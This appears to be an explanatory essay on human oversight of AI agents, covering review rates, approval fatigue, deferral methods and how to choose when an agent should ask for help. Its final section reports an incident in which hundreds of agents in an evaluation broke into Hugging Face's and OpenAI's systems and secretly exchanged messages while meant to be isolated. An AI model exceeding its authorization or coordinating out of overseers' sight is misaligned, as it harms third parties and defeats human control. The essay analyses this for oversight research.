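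Quality did not suffer by the available measures, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps the human reviews that no longer happened had never caught much. But He et al. note that these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Review comments per thousand lines of code fell for both groups, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to code whether or not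 it involved detectable AI use.

In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their author. Developers with little or no prior ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the changes most likely to contain mistakes.

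### Approval by habit

A person who looks at a request may still not read it carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which users who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

Giving people commands they should reject is a better test of how carefully they review requests than their approval rate, which may be high because nearly all the requests are harmless. The blog Hyrax describes such a test by Anthropic, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89%, and its performance did not decline.

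The decline can make a request for approval no longer worthwhile. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and answering a request is itself a loss of 1 unit. A user who blocks 17% of dangerous commands prevents an expected loss of 1.7 units per request, which is more than the loss from answering. A user who blocks only 5% prevents 0.5 units, which is less. An agent that requests approval for fifty harmless commands at the start of a task therefore makes the user's later approvals less useful. It would do better to save its requests for commands that could do real harm.

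Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3% of single commands. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve single commands with little scrutiny. The gap could also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, reviewing one plan interrupts the user far less than forty separate approvals, and it happens before the agent has done work it might have to discard.

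Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to let the classifier screen commands by default, so it had an interest in the result. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If people had checked those too and blocked 13.6% of them, they would have caught about 16 more.

### Called in without the context

Someone who gets a question at step 30 of the quarterly report may answer without catching up on the earlier steps and risk being wrong.

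*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) compares two ways to involve a person when an agent is stuck. The agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. If it hasn't learned that players usually find stone by digging down, it might search the surface indefinitely. The agent first tries to solve the problem itself, then calls an expert after repeated failures. In one version, the expert reads a log of the agent's actions and writes advice, which the agent uses unchanged. In the other, a separate language model asks the expert questions, follows up on vague answers and turns the answers into a plan.

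Ten experienced players served as the experts. The table gives the average results on the hardest tasks.

| Who handles the expert's advice | Success | Expert's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent works alone) | 10% | 0 s | not reported |
| The agent, after the expert reads the log | 68% | 310 s | 1,514 s |
| Smaller language model | 78% | 122 s | 1,326 s |
| Larger language model | 82% | 79 s | 1,266 s |

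When the larger model asked the questions, experts spent about a quarter as much time as they did with the log, and the agent succeeded more often. Some of the time saved probably came from not having to read the log, but the comparison can't show how much, because the model also changed how the advice was handled afterwards. Wang and colleagues had trained this model to look up answers to general-knowledge questions, without any Minecraft data, so the skill of questioning an expert seems to carry over to new subjects.

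Knowing the past may not be enough, because a person also has to judge what an approval will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents show people several simulated futures before asking them to decide. In its example, an agent suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The simulation shows a 30% risk of delay and a later flight that avoids this risk for $50 more. If a delay means a missed connection, the later flight is the better choice for anyone who would lose more than about $167 by missing it.

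This helps only if the numbers are right. If the true risk were 5%, the later flight would pay off only for someone who would lose more than $1,000. He and Lim warn that a language model may invent outcomes, miss important dependencies or be too optimistic about its own plan. An agent that has picked the wrong ledger would probably use figures from that ledger to simulate the board meeting too. Comparing futures also takes time, so it makes most sense for a few decisions with large consequences. Adding two minutes to each of forty approvals would add 80 minutes to the person's work on the quarterly report. He and Lim propose the method without running an experiment, and no users have tested it.

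### Making use of wrong answers

Many deferral methods use the human's answer unchanged, so an inaccurate expert seems to be of no use. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, point out that predictable errors can be corrected. For numerical estimates, their system learns a correction from past answers and makes the final prediction

Ŷ = M + Δ(M − h)

where M is the expert's answer, h is the system's own estimate, and the correction Δ depends on how far apart the two are. The system chooses the correction before it sees the answer.

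Suppose the controller overestimates the electricity bill by 10 units on average, with a random error that has a variance of 4. If the agent uses the controller's estimate as is, the expected squared error is 10² + 4 = 104. The agent's own estimate has an expected squared error of 25, so it shouldn't ask even if asking carries no penalty. But if it subtracts 10 from the controller's answer, the expected squared error falls to 4. Adding a penalty of 5 for asking brings the total to 9, still far less than 25.

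An agent that is still learning the correction can stop asking the expert too early. If it has learned to subtract only 5 so far, the total cost of asking is 5² + 4 + 5 = 34. This is more than 25, so the agent stops asking and never gets the answers it needs to learn the rest. To prevent this, Montreuil and colleagues' method estimates how much of the observed error could be due to the unfinished correction, and keeps asking while the expert's corrected answers might still be worth the fee.

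Under the paper's assumptions, the total extra cost over T decisions, compared with the best possible choices, provably grows no faster than about √T × log T, so the average extra cost per decision approaches zero as T grows. On four test data sets, the method had a lower total cost than seven alternatives that used every answer unchanged.

The method must be given the true value after every decision, whether or not it asked the expert. This is possible for an electricity bill but not for a judgement that nobody checks. The method also can't remove random errors. If the controller were equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, with nothing to indicate which, no correction would make its answer reliable.

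### Guiding an agent for thirty hours

People can also guide an agent without answering specific questions. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Apollo, a system in which people check on an agent from time to time as it works on AI research tasks. If it goes off course, they send it a correction or some general advice. The software delivers the message once the agent finishes its current action, so the agent never has to wait for a person. With Apollo, people guided an agent for more than 30 hours without watching every step.

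Fu and colleagues used the guided runs to train another language model, GLM-4.5, after filtering out actions that had gone wrong. The trained model worked alone on 20 research tasks and scored 21.9 points on average. GLM-4.5 scored 12.7 when trained on runs without human guidance and 11.9 with no extra training. The abstract reports a 28% improvement over training without guidance, but the improvement calculated from these scores is 73%. About a quarter of the gain over the untrained model came from a single task.

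The experiment shows that occasional guidance can produce better training data. It doesn't measure how much the same guidance would help a deployed agent, because nobody guided the model during the test. The scores also don't account for the time people spent giving guidance, which a company would need to know before adopting this approach.

### Comparing deferral thresholds

A company choosing a deferral threshold should compare at least four results: how often tasks succeed, how many minutes people spend, how long tasks take, and how often severe errors happen. An *operating point* is one threshold setting and its results.

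Wang and colleagues measured the first three of these while varying how many times in a row the agent could fail before it called an expert. When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, success fell sharply and completion times became much less predictable. For a wooden sword, which takes fewer steps, success stayed at 100% up to a limit of five. The best limit depends on the task, which an average over both tasks would not show.

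Severe errors can change which operating point is best. The table below uses made-up figures for an agent that asks for help when it estimates that its chance of error is above a threshold.

| Agent asks above | Tasks that succeed | Human minutes per task | Hours to complete | Severe errors per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 80% | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 20% | 88% | 3 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 92% | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
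| 5% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose a successful task is worth 100 units, each minute of human time subtracts 1 and each hour of waiting subtracts 2. Without counting severe errors, the average value per task is 76 if the agent never asks, 80 at the 20% threshold, 77 at the 10% threshold and 61 at the third, so the 20% threshold looks best. If each severe error subtracts another 10,000, the values fall to 56, 68, 72 and 57 respectively, and the 10% threshold is best. The 10% threshold becomes better than the 20% threshold when a severe error subtracts more than about 4,300, or 43 times the value of a successful task.

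The human minutes should include time spent on failed tasks and on interventions the agent didn't request. Otherwise a threshold can appear to need little human time because the count omits the time users spend on problems they had to notice themselves. The company should also test every threshold on the same tasks, with people who handle a realistic number of requests. Someone reviewing three test cases will probably catch more errors than someone on their fiftieth request of the day.

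Severe errors are the hardest of the four to measure. A test of 500 tasks has a 55% chance of containing no severe errors at the 20% threshold and a 78% chance at the 10% threshold, so it could hardly distinguish the two. If n tasks contain no severe errors, testers can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 in 10,000 would therefore take about 6,000 tasks without a severe error. Testers can instead create dangerous situations on purpose, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. This measures how often people catch severe errors, but not how often such errors would occur in ordinary work.

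### When agents exceed their authorization

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI discovered agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

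The same document reports that the agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, so the averages showed no sign that the incident was coming. These averages measure whether agents completed the requested work, not whether the agents did something forbidden elsewhere. Even if forbidden actions counted as failures, one in 10,000 tasks would lower an 80% success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if the company then had to stop its agents for two weeks, it could lose thousands of tasks.

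The table of operating points also assumes that severe errors occur independently. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join on average, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to join. According to METR, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. When agents can influence each other, or share a model with the same flaw, a company can't estimate its worst loss by multiplying the risk of a single run by the number of runs.

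A stricter threshold for asking may not prevent this kind of loss. It makes an agent ask when it is uncertain, but an agent can be confident that an action will work and still not be allowed to take it. OpenAI responded with measures that don't depend on the agent's decision to ask, including tighter limits on its research environments and more monitoring.

On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. As a result, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% over the following week, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop.
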